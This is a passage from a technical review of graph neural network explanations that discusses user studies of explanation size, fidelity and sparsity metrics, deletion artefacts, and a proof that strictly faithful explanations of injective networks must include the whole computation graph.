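Liu and colleagues varied how well a subgraph reproduces the network's prediction. For each of five papers from Cora, they made two explanation subgraphs, one on which the network gave class probabilities close to those for the full graph and one on which it gave noticeably different ones. Ten people who had used Google Scholar rated all ten cases, believing they were evaluating a graph-based search engine. For each case, they saw the larger graph, the explanation subgraph and two versions of the subgraph with some edges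 removed, each with a bar chart of the seven class probabilities.

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they would accept the probabilities from the subgraph in place of those from the full graph. Acceptance was clearly higher when the subgraph reproduced the prediction well (t = −6.4 for poor subgraphs compared with good ones), and highest when removing a few edges also changed the probabilities a lot. Some participants accepted poor subgraphs too, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a deeper analysis of those cases.

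The experiment's 100 answers to each question come from only ten people and five papers, so the very low p-values (below 0.00001 for the interaction between the two factors) make the evidence look stronger than it is. Participants could also answer by comparing two bar charts, without understanding the subgraph. Still, the result is a reason to worry about what short explanations omit, because people were less willing to accept a subgraph when a chart showed that it failed to reproduce the prediction, and ordinary explanations don't include such a chart. The experiment does not address size, because Liu and colleagues did not vary it as a separate factor. They assumed from the start that the full graph was too complicated to interpret.

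Armgaan and colleagues compared explanations drawn as subgraphs with explanations written as text. Their 60 participants had backgrounds in computer science or engineering and at least a basic knowledge of machine learning. Each answered five questions about what a network had learned about a whole class of nodes, such as the inactive users of a question-and-answer site. Every question presented the same explanation as text and as a drawing. The text left out node features to keep the comparison fair, because a drawing can't easily show them.

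| Question | Dataset | Preferred text | Preferred subgraph | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TAGCora (citations) | 43 | 17 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | Questions (website users) | 41 | 19 | 0.0031 |
| 3 | Questions (website users) | 36 | 24 | 0.0775 |
| 4 | BAShapes (synthetic) | 42 | 18 | 0.0013 |
| 5 | BAShapes (synthetic) | 38 | 22 | 0.0259 |
| All | | 200 | 100 | < 0.0001 |

For the third question, Armgaan and colleagues deliberately chose a small, simple subgraph to check that participants weren't choosing text out of habit. The preference for text was not significant on that question, but this is weak evidence that people dislike subgraphs only when they are large. Of the participants, 36 still chose text, just two fewer than on the fifth question, where the preference was significant. The share who chose text was 60% on the third question and 68% on the other four together. A simple test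 that treats all answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.22 for this difference. Also, only one question had a deliberately small subgraph, so something else about that question could explain the result.

The overall preference for text is more secure. Of the 60 participants, 45 chose text more often than subgraphs, and this comparison counts each person once instead of treating their five answers as separate evidence. (The appendix gives the total number of comparisons as 275 in one place, but the figure is 300 elsewhere in the paper.) The instructions may have favoured text, though, because they asked participants to consider whether an explanation would generalise to every node of the class, and a sentence can state a general rule more easily than a drawing of particular nodes can. The welcome page also told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, so the survey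 measured only their preferences.

Cedro and Martens asked 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to rate three forms of explanation: GNNExplainer's subgraph with a list of important features, a short narrative that the language model GPT-4o wrote from the explainer's output and the underlying data, and the two together. Each participant saw all three for two tasks, predicting whether a basketball player earned more than the median salary and predicting a film's rating. The table gives average agreement, from 1 to 5, with a positive statement about each quality.

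| Quality | Subgraph and features | Narrative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Insightfulness | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Confidence | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Convincingness | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Suitability for communication | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Usability | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The narrative alone scored significantly higher than the subgraph on understandability, satisfaction, convincingness and suitability for communication. The narrative and subgraph together scored significantly higher than the subgraph alone on all eight qualities, and 19 of the 20 participants considered the narratives a useful addition.

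All the subgraphs had seven nodes, so these ratings can't show whether a different number would have been better. The average of 3.3 is only just above the neutral point, so a small subgraph isn't automatically easy to understand. Participants gave the highest average ratings to the combination, the longest of the three explanations. Its advantage over the narrative alone was significant only for communication, but there is no sign here that people wanted less material.

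High ratings don't show that participants understood the network, either. One narrative about a basketball player includes the claim that players in his position "often command higher salaries". This claim about basketball doesn't come from GNNExplainer's scores, and it may make the explanation more convincing without making it more faithful. To measure understanding, Cedro and Martens would have needed a task with right and wrong answers, such as predicting the network's output for another player.

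### Designs that cannot test sparsity

Two larger studies cannot separate the effect of an explanation's size from the effect of the instructions given to participants. In *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) recruited 70 volunteers to judge explanations of why a film review was positive or negative. Each volunteer answered ten questions, drawn from a set of 32 reviews, by choosing the best of several marked graphs of the review's words. The instructions described a good explanation as "concise, informative, and the rational cause" of the sentiment, so any preference for short explanations may have come from the instructions.

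The volunteers also had to identify what caused the sentence's sentiment, not what caused the network's prediction, so their answers measure plausibility. In the practice example, the sentence is "is more of an ordeal than an amusement", and the instructions suggest that the best explanation is the one that marks "ordeal". They list marking plain words such as "more than" as a fault in another explanation. If the network had relied on "more than", the volunteers would have learned to reject the faithful explanation. Wu and colleagues nevertheless use the volunteers' ranking of six explainers to check a measure of faithfulness.

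In *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering*, Tilli and Vu (2024) deliberately excluded size when they asked people to compare explanations. Their system answers questions about an image using a graph of the objects in it, and marks the objects on which it bases the answer. The researchers told the 60 participants that both explanations in a pair had the same number of nodes, and asked them not to judge whether there were too many. Each participant compared 18 pairs, and 473 of the 1,080 comparisons ended in a tie.

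Fixing the number of nodes is a good way to compare methods of selecting them, which was the study's purpose, but it can't test whether people would prefer fewer nodes. The participants' ranking of three selection methods matched the ranking by two automatic measures, one of which is the share of the question's words that appear in the explanation. With only three methods, this match is weak evidence that the measures reflect people's preferences. The share of words also tends to rise with the number of nodes. For the method that participants liked best, it averages 71% with two nodes and 89% with six. If people care mainly about seeing the relevant objects, they might prefer the six-node version, but participants couldn't choose between sizes. Tilli and Vu mention the fixed size as a limitation, because some questions may need a more complex explanation than others.

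### Experiments that vary size in other models

Researchers have varied the size of explanations more carefully for models simpler than GNNs. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used sets of if–then rules and varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms were repeated. Participants had to work out the system's answer from the rules, check a suggested answer, or decide whether a change to the input would make a suggested answer right or wrong.

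More complex rules generally made people slower and less satisfied, but had little clear effect on their accuracy. New concepts made the task harder than repeated terms did. These results support limiting the size of explanations when time is short, but they don't show that people misunderstand longer ones. They also suggest that the number of nodes is a crude measure of difficulty. Twenty marked atoms of familiar kinds may take less effort to understand than five marked papers whose subjects the reader has to look up. But the rule sets were small enough for people to work through, so the results may not extend to explanations with hundreds of nodes.

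Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) measured prediction and error detection separately in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Their experiments had 3,800 participants and used models that estimate New York apartment prices. The models had two or eight features, and participants saw either the model's internal weights or only its output. The two sizes made practically the same predictions, so the researchers could change the number of features without changing the model's behaviour.

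People who saw the weights of a two-feature model were better at predicting its output. This is probably the clearest experimental support for short explanations, and it concerns understanding rather than taste. But the participants did not follow the model's advice more closely. Those who saw a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than those who saw only its output, apparently because they had too much information. An explanation can therefore help people predict a model in ordinary cases but distract them from its mistakes in unusual ones.

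The two-feature model also differs from a short explanation of a large GNN because the model used only two features, so a short description of it left nothing out. An explainer that marks ten nodes when the network used several hundred gives the reader just as little to read, but it omits most of the computation. The benefit that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found might not apply to such an explanation.

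Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied omission more directly in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* Their 17 participants used a music recommender with explanations that varied in soundness (how truthfully they described the system) and completeness (how much of the system they described). More complete explanations, at least with certain kinds of information, helped participants understand more accurately how the recommender worked. They also made the effort of reading seem more worthwhile. Explanations with very low soundness, which oversimplified the system, increased mental demand and reduced trust.

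These results favour completeness, but the study had only 17 participants, so it is more useful for suggesting how people reason than for measuring the size of an effect. Completeness in a music recommender also isn't the same as the number of marked nodes. Telling someone that the system considers both their own listening history and that of similar users adds a new kind of information, while marking the 200th neighbour in a graph may only add another example of what they have already seen. The study therefore gives more reason to be cautious about leaving out whole parts of a computation than to show every node.

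### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of marked nodes in a GNN explanation and measured how well people understand the network. Such an experiment could show three groups the same prediction, with 5, 20 or 100 nodes marked, then ask everyone to predict the network's output after a change to the graph. The researchers could record accuracy, time and preference separately.

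Whether five marked nodes make a good explanation probably depends on the network. They could be ideal if the network uses only those five. In the earlier example, where the label changes only after 151 deletions, marking five neighbours could easily mislead, because a reader might reasonably expect deleting them to change the label.

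## How does measured faithfulness change with the size of an explanation?

Larger explanations usually score better on sufficiency, and an explanation that marks the whole graph gets a perfect score. The most common necessity scores fail to offset this because they don't fall when an explanation includes irrelevant edges. Most tests also delete parts of the graph, so the network's output may change because the remaining graph has an unusual shape as well as because information is missing. A fidelity value therefore means little without the explanation's size, the deletion rule and the score of a random explanation of similar size.

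### Fidelity minus and fidelity plus

The two standard scores come from running the network again on each part of the graph. With $c$ for the predicted class, $G_S$ for the explanation subgraph and $G_C$ for its complement, they are

$$\text{Fid}^- = |P(c \mid G) - P(c \mid G_S)| \qquad \text{Fid}^+ = |P(c \mid G) - P(c \mid G_C)|$$

Low fidelity minus indicates that an explanation is sufficient for the prediction, and high fidelity plus indicates that it is necessary. Suppose a network labels nitrobenzene mutagenic with a probability of 0.90. If the probability is 0.85 for the NO₂ group alone and 0.30 for the molecule without it, fidelity minus is 0.05 and fidelity plus is 0.60.

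Some researchers compare labels instead of probabilities and report the share of predictions whose label changes. This measure is coarser because, with two classes, a fall in the predicted label's probability from 0.90 to 0.55 counts as no change.

Each score deletes either the whole complement or the whole explanation at once. The random-deletion versions, RFid⁻ and RFid⁺, instead delete a random selection of edges from the complement and the explanation, respectively, repeat this many times and average the change.

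Azzolin and colleagues combine the two sides into one faithfulness score. If $\Delta_C$ is the average change in the output after altering the complement and $\Delta_S$ the average change after altering the explanation, they compute

$$\text{Suf} = e^{-\Delta_C} \qquad \text{Nec} = 1 - e^{-\Delta_S} \qquad \text{Faith} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Suf} \cdot \text{Nec}}{\text{Suf} + \text{Nec}}$$

The last formula is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so high sufficiency can't make up for poor necessity. In the nitrobenzene example, sufficiency is 0.95 and necessity is 0.45, which gives a combined score of 0.61, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.70.

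When $\Delta_S$ is a change in probability, it is at most 1, so necessity can't exceed 0.63 and the combined score can't exceed 0.77. Other ways of measuring the change give different limits.

### Reading a fidelity–sparsity curve

A fidelity–sparsity curve shows how fidelity changes as the explanation grows. To draw one, researchers rank the edges by the explainer's scores, keep the top 5%, 10%, 20% and so on, and compute fidelity at each size. Comparing two explainers at equal sparsity uses only one point from each curve.

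Every fidelity-minus curve ends at 0, because nothing is deleted when the explanation includes the whole graph. This holds for a random ranking too, so the useful information is how early the curve gets close to 0.

A simple example is the earlier network that labels a node positive when at least 250 of its 400 neighbours have some property. Here all 400 have the property, and the scores below are 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't.

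| Neighbours marked | Sparsity | Fidelity minus | Fidelity plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.63 | 1 | 0 |
| 151 | 0.62 | 1 | 1 |
| 250 | 0.38 | 0 | 1 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An explanation containing ten neighbours is neither necessary nor sufficient. It becomes necessary at 151 neighbours, because deleting them leaves only 249, and also sufficient at 250.

As with effective compactness, a late drop in fidelity minus can come from a poor ranking or from the network itself. The neighbours here are interchangeable, so every ranking gives the same curve. The table also shows a weakness of fidelity plus, which stays at 1 while the explanation grows from 250 to 400 neighbours.

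Published curves are usually averages over many predictions, which hides jumps in the curves for individual predictions. If faithfulness is measured by whether the predicted label changes, an average of 0.2 at some sparsity means that a fifth of the labels changed and the rest stayed the same.

### Random subgraphs on text graphs

*From Nodes to Narratives* (Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) shows that high fidelity can mean little when an explanation is large. The paper studies graphs whose nodes have texts, such as papers or web pages. Its method, GSPELL, gives a language model the texts of the neighbouring nodes and the GNN's internal representations of those nodes. The language model then selects nodes as supporting the predicted label, and these form the explanation.

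This study defines fidelity as the share of predictions for which the explanation subgraph alone gets the original label, so higher is better. The random baseline samples half of the nodes in each computation graph.

| Explanation | Cora: fidelity | Cora: nodes | WikiCS: fidelity | WikiCS: nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target node only | 77.5% | 1 | 72.3% | 1 |
| GSPELL | 86.5% | 2.1 | 86.5% | 12.8 |
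| Plain language model | 94.5% | 3.3 | 91.4% | 21.2 |
| Random half | 93.7% | 18.7 | 93.3% | 995 |
| GNNExplainer | 96.5% | 17.9 | 99.0% | 1,931 |

On Cora, GNNExplainer beats a random selection of about the same size by less than three percentage points. Baghershahi and colleagues explain that neighbours in such graphs often share a category, so almost any large sample of them supports the same label. On LIAR, which they also test, the target node alone reproduces every prediction, so fidelity can't distinguish good explainers from useless ones.

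The comparison between GSPELL and GNNExplainer is less clear. On Cora, GSPELL's explanations average two nodes and GNNExplainer's average 18, but GSPELL's fidelity is ten points lower, a larger gap than the paper's "marginally lower" suggests. The plain language model's fidelity is eight points higher than GSPELL's, and its explanations have about one more node. None of the three methods is best on both size and fidelity, so the choice depends on how much gain in fidelity justifies an extra node.

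A deletion test gives similarly mixed results. Removing GNNExplainer's nodes on Cora lowers the network's accuracy by 15.8 points, compared with 7.8 for the same number of random nodes. For GSPELL, the figures are 5.8 and 1.2. Baghershahi and colleagues compare the ratios of these drops, on which GSPELL does better (about five to one against two to one), but GNNExplainer does better on the differences (8.0 points against 4.6). Ratios are also unreliable when the drop from removing random nodes is close to zero. On WikiCS, removing GNNExplainer's nodes lowers accuracy no more than removing the same number of random nodes. This is unsurprising because its explanations there have almost 2,000 nodes and often cover nearly the whole neighbourhood.

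Experts in the study also rated both kinds of explanation on ten predictions. On Cora, the average understandability rating was 2.9 for GNNExplainer and 3.2 for GSPELL, with standard deviations above 1. On a graph of Amazon products, GNNExplainer was slightly ahead. The explanations differed in form as well as size, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of having fewer nodes, but they don't suggest a large benefit.

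### Necessity scores that ignore padding

If sufficiency rewards large explanations, necessity has to penalise the irrelevant edges in them. Azzolin and colleagues prove that fidelity plus and its random-deletion version do not. Their example is a line of nodes,

$$u_1 \leftarrow u_2 \leftarrow u_3 \leftarrow \cdots \leftarrow u_n$$

and a one-layer network that predicts a label for $u_1$. With one layer, only the edge from $u_2$ to $u_1$ can matter. A perfect explanation marks that edge, and a badly padded one marks the whole line.

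Fidelity plus deletes everything the explanation marks. In both cases $u_1$ loses its only connection, so the network makes its prediction from $u_1$ alone and the scores are identical. Random deletion doesn't help, because it removes each marked edge with the same fixed probability, so the chance of losing the important edge doesn't depend on the size of the explanation.

Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges, $b$, chosen at random from the explanation. Padding the explanation with irrelevant edges then protects the important ones, because the deletions are less likely to hit them. If an explanation has one relevant edge, the chance of deleting it is as follows.

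| Edges in the explanation | Each edge deleted with probability 0.3 | 30% of the explanation deleted | Three edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The number of deletions shouldn't depend on the size of the individual graph either. In another of their examples, an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and the number of edges deleted from it is 10% of the number in the graph. If the graph has ten edges, one edge is deleted, with a 50% chance that it is the relevant one. If the graph has 20 edges, two are deleted, which removes the whole explanation. The score changes although the explanation is the same, so Azzolin and colleagues set $b$ as a share of the average graph size in the dataset.

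One test used Motif2, a synthetic dataset in which a small pattern of nodes determines the label. The explanations came from GSAT, a self-explainable network that learns a probability for each edge. When the explanation grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, random-deletion fidelity plus went from 18 to 21 (out of 100), a difference within the variation between training runs, but the fixed-budget score fell from 54 to 34.

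The budget in this test was 30% of the average graph size. In a graph of average size, deleting that much removes the entire 30% explanation but only a third of the 90% one, which explains much of the fall. Because explanations that fit within the budget are deleted entirely, the score also can't detect irrelevant edges in them. If $b$ is 10, an explanation of one relevant edge is deleted entirely whether or not nine irrelevant edges are added to it.

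A fixed budget can also make an explanation look padded when the network actually uses many edges. In the network with 400 neighbours, deleting 30 edges leaves 370 neighbours with the property, and the label stays the same. Every explanation would therefore have a label-based necessity of 0, including the one with exactly 250 neighbours. A low score shows that the network can do without a few of the marked edges, but those edges may still contribute to the prediction along with hundreds of others.

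### Graphs unlike the training data

Deleting edges or nodes often produces a graph that would never appear in the training data. For example, removing a few bonds from a molecule can break the rules of valency. The unusual structure of such a fragment may affect the network's output.

Wu and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. One of their datasets, TR3, has 3,000 graphs, each a random tree with a house, cycle or crane shape attached. The network has to identify the shape. Its average probability for the correct class was 0.958 on full graphs but only 0.438 on the shape by itself, even though only the shape determines the label. For handwritten digits converted to graphs, the averages were 0.982 and 0.408. In one TR3 example, the network assigned "house" a probability of 0.21 when given the complete house, but 0.70 when given a subgraph with less of the relevant information.

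A low score for the correct shape could also mean that the network relied partly on the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to the change in the kind of graph, and their observation that the network labelled many different fragments "cycle" supports this. Fidelity minus alone can't distinguish the two possibilities.

On a fidelity–sparsity curve, fidelity minus is least reliable at high sparsity, where the network receives only a small fragment of the graph. Fidelity plus is similarly unreliable at low sparsity, because deleting a large explanation also leaves a small fragment. As an explanation grows, sufficiency may improve because the subgraph contains more of the evidence, or only because it looks more like a normal graph.

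Random deletion is a partial remedy, since removing a few edges at a time keeps the graph closer to the original. Wu and colleagues go further and fill in what is missing:

1. They train a generator on full graphs and subgraphs, so that it learns which edges typically accompany a given subgraph.
2. For each explanation, the generator produces many plausible graphs that contain it (50 in one of their examples).
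3. The network makes a prediction for each completed graph.
4. A weighted average of these predictions, with an adjustment from causal inference for the distorting effect of deletion, becomes the explanation's score.

To check the method, they ranked six explainers by how much of the correct shape or digit each one found, and compared this ranking with the rankings from ordinary deletion scores and completed-graph scores. The rank correlation was 0.01 on TR3 and −0.14 on the digits for ordinary deletion. For completed graphs, it was 0.94 on both, so on each dataset the two rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring explainers.

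The 0.94 result is less decisive than it appears, because it covers only six explainers and assumes that the network uses the correct shape. The completed graphs are also imperfect. On TR3, they raised the average probability for the correct shape from 0.438 to 0.603, still far below 0.958. When Wu and colleagues compared individual explanations instead of whole explainers, the correlation for GNNExplainer on the digits rose from −0.11 to only 0.17.

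One sufficiency test from Azzolin and colleagues can replace an explanation's complement with the complement from another graph in the dataset, so it doesn't need a generator. They compared it on Motif2 with a test that only deletes edges, using three networks with built-in explanations.

| Network | Replacement and deletion | Deletion only |
|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 |

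LECI leads in one column and GSAT in the other. The gaps between the leading methods are small compared with the variation between runs, so the change of leader is weak evidence on its own. But Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, two sufficiency tests can disagree by as much as the scale allows. A faithfulness score should therefore be reported with a description of how the test changed the graph.

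### Zorro's randomised inputs

Funke and colleagues' method, Zorro, keeps the graph's edges and randomises the features instead. An explanation is a set of nodes and a set of features. The selected features of the selected nodes keep their true values, and every other entry gets a random value that the same feature takes somewhere in the dataset. The score, RDT-Fidelity, is the share of these randomised inputs for which the network still predicts the original label. Zorro uses 100 randomised inputs per test.

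Validity, a simpler test, sets everything unmarked to zero and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. Even an explanation that marks nothing can pass. In Funke and colleagues' four-node example, mentioned earlier, the network assigns class 1 if the features add up to zero or more. An empty explanation sets every feature to zero, so the label stays class 1.

Random fillings reveal this kind of accident but do not reduce the score to zero. If each of the four features is equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to 3, the sum is at least zero in 76% of cases, so the empty explanation has an RDT-Fidelity of 0.76. Scores on real data were lower and depended partly on the number of classes. Empty explanations scored 0.15 to 0.18 on Cora, which has seven classes, and 0.36 to 0.42 on PubMed, a citation network with three. They also scored low on the simpler test, averaging 0.08 to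 0.50 across datasets and networks. An empty explanation can pass for a single prediction but normally does not.

The empty explanation is most useful as a baseline. On Cora, with a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN, Input×Gradient had a validity of 0.22 and an RDT-Fidelity of 0.15, the same as marking nothing. GNNExplainer had a validity of 0.89 but an RDT-Fidelity of 0.71, so some of its explanations depended on the unmarked values being zero.

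Zorro builds an explanation by starting with nothing and repeatedly adding the node or feature that raises RDT-Fidelity most, until the score passes a chosen threshold. Comparing thresholds shows how much larger an explanation must be to be more faithful. The table converts the average entropies on Cora into effective counts, for a GCN and for a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums its neighbours' messages instead of averaging them.

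| Network | Effective count | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Nodes | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| GCN | Features | 6.8 | 14.7 |
| GIN | Nodes | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| GIN | Features | 33 | 77 |

The higher threshold requires about a third more nodes but more than twice as many features. The cost also depends on the network, with the GIN needing about five times as many features as the GCN at either threshold. Even so, these explanations mark fewer than ten nodes, which shows that high faithfulness by this test doesn't always require a large subgraph. (GNNExplainer's feature masks had an entropy of 7.27, the natural logarithm of 1,433, so they gave almost equal weight to every feature in Cora.)

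Zorro does better on RDT-Fidelity partly because it searches for explanations that score well on this measure. It also had a validity of 1.00 on Cora with the GCN, although it didn't directly optimise validity.

Keeping the edges avoids the small fragments that deletion creates, but a paper with randomly chosen words is also unlike anything in the training data. The test also can't identify which connections matter. On Motif2, where every node has the same features, a random filling would change nothing, so the empty explanation would get a perfect score.

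### GraphFramEx's combined score

Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, handle the trade-off by fixing the explanation's size and then scoring both sides of faithfulness together. They keep the ten highest-scoring edges, whatever the size of the graph, because they consider larger explanations unintelligible to people. Their characterization score is the harmonic mean of fidelity plus and one minus fidelity minus, based on labels:

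$$\text{charact} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Fid}^+ \cdot (1 - \text{Fid}^-)}{\text{Fid}^+ + (1 - \text{Fid}^-)}$$

Users can give more weight to the side they care about more. With equal weights, an explainer scores 0.33 if its subgraphs keep the label 95% of the time but deleting them changes the label only 20% of the time.

Amara and colleagues compared twelve explainers on ten public datasets. Most produced sufficient explanations with ten edges, but few produced necessary ones. Only three had a fidelity plus above 0.6 in at least one of the four settings: Saliency, which uses the gradient of the output; Occlusion, which records the change from deleting each edge in turn; and Distance, which selects edges close to the target node. Saliency had the best combined score overall, but Occlusion was better for sufficiency.

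The ranking didn't hold on a graph of eBay transactions with 289,000 nodes, about 1% of them fraudulent. There, GNNExplainer was by far the most effective at explaining correctly detected fraud, and its explanations were both sufficient and necessary. The overall ranking on public data only partly measures faithfulness to the network, because two of the four settings behind it compare the explanation with the true label instead of the network's prediction.

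Amara and colleagues expect explanations that are too large to lose necessity because they contain irrelevant edges, but their score uses ordinary fidelity plus, which does not detect such edges. In Baghershahi and colleagues' results for Cora, the target node alone keeps its label in 77.5% of cases, so deleting all its neighbours changes the label in 22.5%. An explanation that marks every edge would therefore have a fidelity minus of 0, a fidelity plus of 0.225 and a characterization score of 0.37, which is higher than the 0.33 in the earlier example. The explanations stay small because of the ten-edge limit rather than the score.

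The same figures suggest that necessary explanations are rare partly because a paper's own words can determine its label. When they do, no set of citations is necessary for the prediction, however good the explainer is.

### Searching for Pareto-optimal subgraphs

Combining sufficiency and necessity into one score requires choosing how much weight to give each. Liu and colleagues avoid this choice by looking for Pareto-optimal explanations, meaning those for which no other candidate is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. They wanted explanations to be both sufficient and necessary because of their user study, described earlier.

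The candidates are connected, acyclic subgraphs that include the target node and have at most $C$ nodes, with $C$ no higher than five. The method computes the faithfulness and counterfactual relevance of each candidate. Faithfulness is the negative of a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities on the full graph and on the subgraph, so 0 is perfect. Counterfactual relevance is the change in faithfulness when part of the subgraph is removed, divided by the size of that part.

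The search starts from the target node and adds one edge at a time until it has tried every allowed subgraph. It then ranks the candidates separately on each objective and picks the one with the lowest sum of ranks.

| Candidate | Faithfulness | Counterfactual relevance | Ranks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.05 | 0.2 | 1 and 3 | 4 |
| Q | −0.10 | 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| R | −0.12 | 0.4 | 3 and 2 | 5 |

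Q beats R on both objectives, so R is not Pareto-optimal. P and Q both are, and the method picks Q. Liu and colleagues prove that the candidate with the lowest sum is always Pareto-optimal, because any candidate at least as good on both objectives and better on one would have a lower sum. Using ranks also avoids putting the two values on a common scale, which varies from node to node.

The search found the most faithful subgraphs on all nine datasets. On Cora, its average faithfulness was −0.049, compared with −0.213 for GNNExplainer at the same size limit, and its counterfactual relevance was 0.467, compared with 0.225. Random edge weights did slightly better than GNNExplainer on both measures (−0.196 and 0.240). Similarly, random subgraphs nearly matched GNNExplainer in the study of text graphs.

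This method sets a fixed limit on explanation size rather than optimizing it, so the search can't show whether a sixth node would be worth adding. When Liu and colleagues varied the limit $C$ on Citeseer, another citation network, larger limits improved faithfulness and reduced counterfactual relevance. The limit also seems to reduce faithfulness more on some graphs than on others. For a network of Facebook pages, the best average faithfulness was −0.199, about four times as far from perfect as on Cora. With two classes, a divergence of that size corresponds to a probability falling from 0.90 on the full graph to about 0.73 on the subgraph.

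Trying every subgraph is feasible because the limit is so low. On Cora and Citeseer, the search took at most three seconds per node on average.

Counterfactual relevance also differs from necessity in the full graph, because Liu and colleagues remove nodes from the explanation subgraph, not from the original input. Removing a neighbour may change the prediction for a five-node subgraph but not for the full graph of 400 nodes. The search could therefore return a five-node subgraph with high counterfactual relevance even though deleting all five nodes from the full graph would leave the prediction unchanged.

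## Must a faithful explanation include everything the network reads?

Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for one important class of GNNs, an explanation that is faithful in the strictest sense must include the whole computation graph, so it is the same whatever the network has learned. In the proof, every change in the output counts, however small. If small changes don't matter to the reader, five nodes may be enough for one network while another needs most of the graph. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 include both kinds of case, though few show how many nodes share the influence.

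### Strict faithfulness in injective networks

Ordinary scores such as fidelity average the effects of some chosen changes to the graph, whereas strict faithfulness must hold for every change. An explanation is strictly faithful if it is both strictly sufficient, meaning that no change to the complement alters the network's output, and strictly necessary, meaning that every change to the explanation does alter it.

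The proof concerns injective networks. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, and for a GNN this depends largely on how each node combines its neighbours' messages. Taking the maximum is not injective, because the values 1 and 3 give the same result as 2 and 3. Averaging can't distinguish 1 and 3 from 2 and 2. Adding can't either, since both pairs total 4, but if the network squares the values first, the totals are 10 and 8. GIN sums neighbours' messages and uses learned transformations in a similar way, so it can in principle keep different neighbourhoods apart. Researchers value this property because it lets a GNN match the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart and the upper limit for ordinary message passing.

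Proposition 4 in Azzolin and colleagues' paper covers injective networks with two output classes. In node classification with $L$ layers, an explanation is strictly faithful if and only if it is the node's $L$-hop neighbourhood. In graph classification, it has to be the whole graph. The argument is short:

1. Suppose an explanation leaves out one edge of the computation graph.
2. The edge then belongs to the complement, so a test of sufficiency can delete it.
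3. Because the network is injective, the deletion changes the output, and the explanation fails. A strictly sufficient explanation therefore includes the entire computation graph.
4. Nothing outside the computation graph can affect the output, so covering the computation graph is also enough.
5. An explanation that goes further and marks an edge outside the computation graph is not strictly necessary, because deleting that edge changes nothing.

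The resulting explanation depends only on the graph and the number of layers. For a two-layer network classifying a paper in Cora, it is everything within two citation links of that paper, which anyone could list before training. A network that has learned to recognise the paper's subject gets the same explanation as one with random weights, as long as both are injective. The explanation therefore doesn't help someone find which citations led to a wrong label. Azzolin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between expressivity and explainability, because the more inputs a network can tell apart, the less a strictly faithful explanation can omit.

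### What the proof assumes

The sufficiency half of the proof holds under a weaker assumption than injectivity. An element must be in the explanation if at least one allowed change to it alters the output. The earlier network that computes 2A + 2B + C = 5 is not injective, because changing A from 1 to 0 and B from 2 to 3 leaves the total at 5. A strictly sufficient explanation still has to include all three nodes, since changing any one of them alone alters the total.

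The explanation in this example fails strict necessity because changing A and B together alters the explanation but not the output. If the test allows such replacements, no explanation of the exact total is strictly faithful. Dropping injectivity therefore doesn't guarantee a shorter explanation. It helps when some of the input doesn't affect the output. For example, when a network takes the maximum over 400 neighbours, deleting any neighbour below the maximum has no effect.

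The proposition also excludes tests that add new nodes or edges. If additions are allowed, an explanation containing the whole graph can fail the sufficiency test. For example, attaching an NO₂ group to a harmless molecule can change its label even when the explanation includes every original atom. Azzolin and colleagues note that a strictly faithful explanation may not exist in that case.

The restriction to two classes matters when the test uses only the probability of the predicted class. With two classes, any change in the output changes that probability. With seven, a deletion might move probability between the other six classes while the predicted class stays at 0.40. A measure that compares all the probabilities would still detect the change.

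For node classification, each layer must also draw only on a node's direct neighbours. Some architectures instead add a virtual node linked to every other node, or let all pairs of nodes exchange information directly. One node's computation graph can then be the entire input.

The proposition does not cover self-explainable GNNs, because their extractor can keep the part of the graph outside the explanation from reaching the classifier. Azzolin and colleagues describe an ideal version in which a strictly faithful explanation can be informative. Its extractor selects the same subgraph however the rest of the graph changes, and its injective classifier receives only that subgraph with its original features. They regard this version as a conceptual blueprint more than a usable design, partly because other researchers doubt that training can produce an injective classifier.

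### Injectivity in trained networks

A network run on a computer can't be exactly injective when it has more possible inputs than possible outputs. A 32-bit output probability can take about 4.3 billion values, while the 1,433 yes-or-no word features of a single Cora paper allow $2^{1433}$ combinations. Some different inputs must therefore give exactly the same probability. This doesn't settle whether a particular deletion leaves the output unchanged, so it is more useful to look at what trained networks do.

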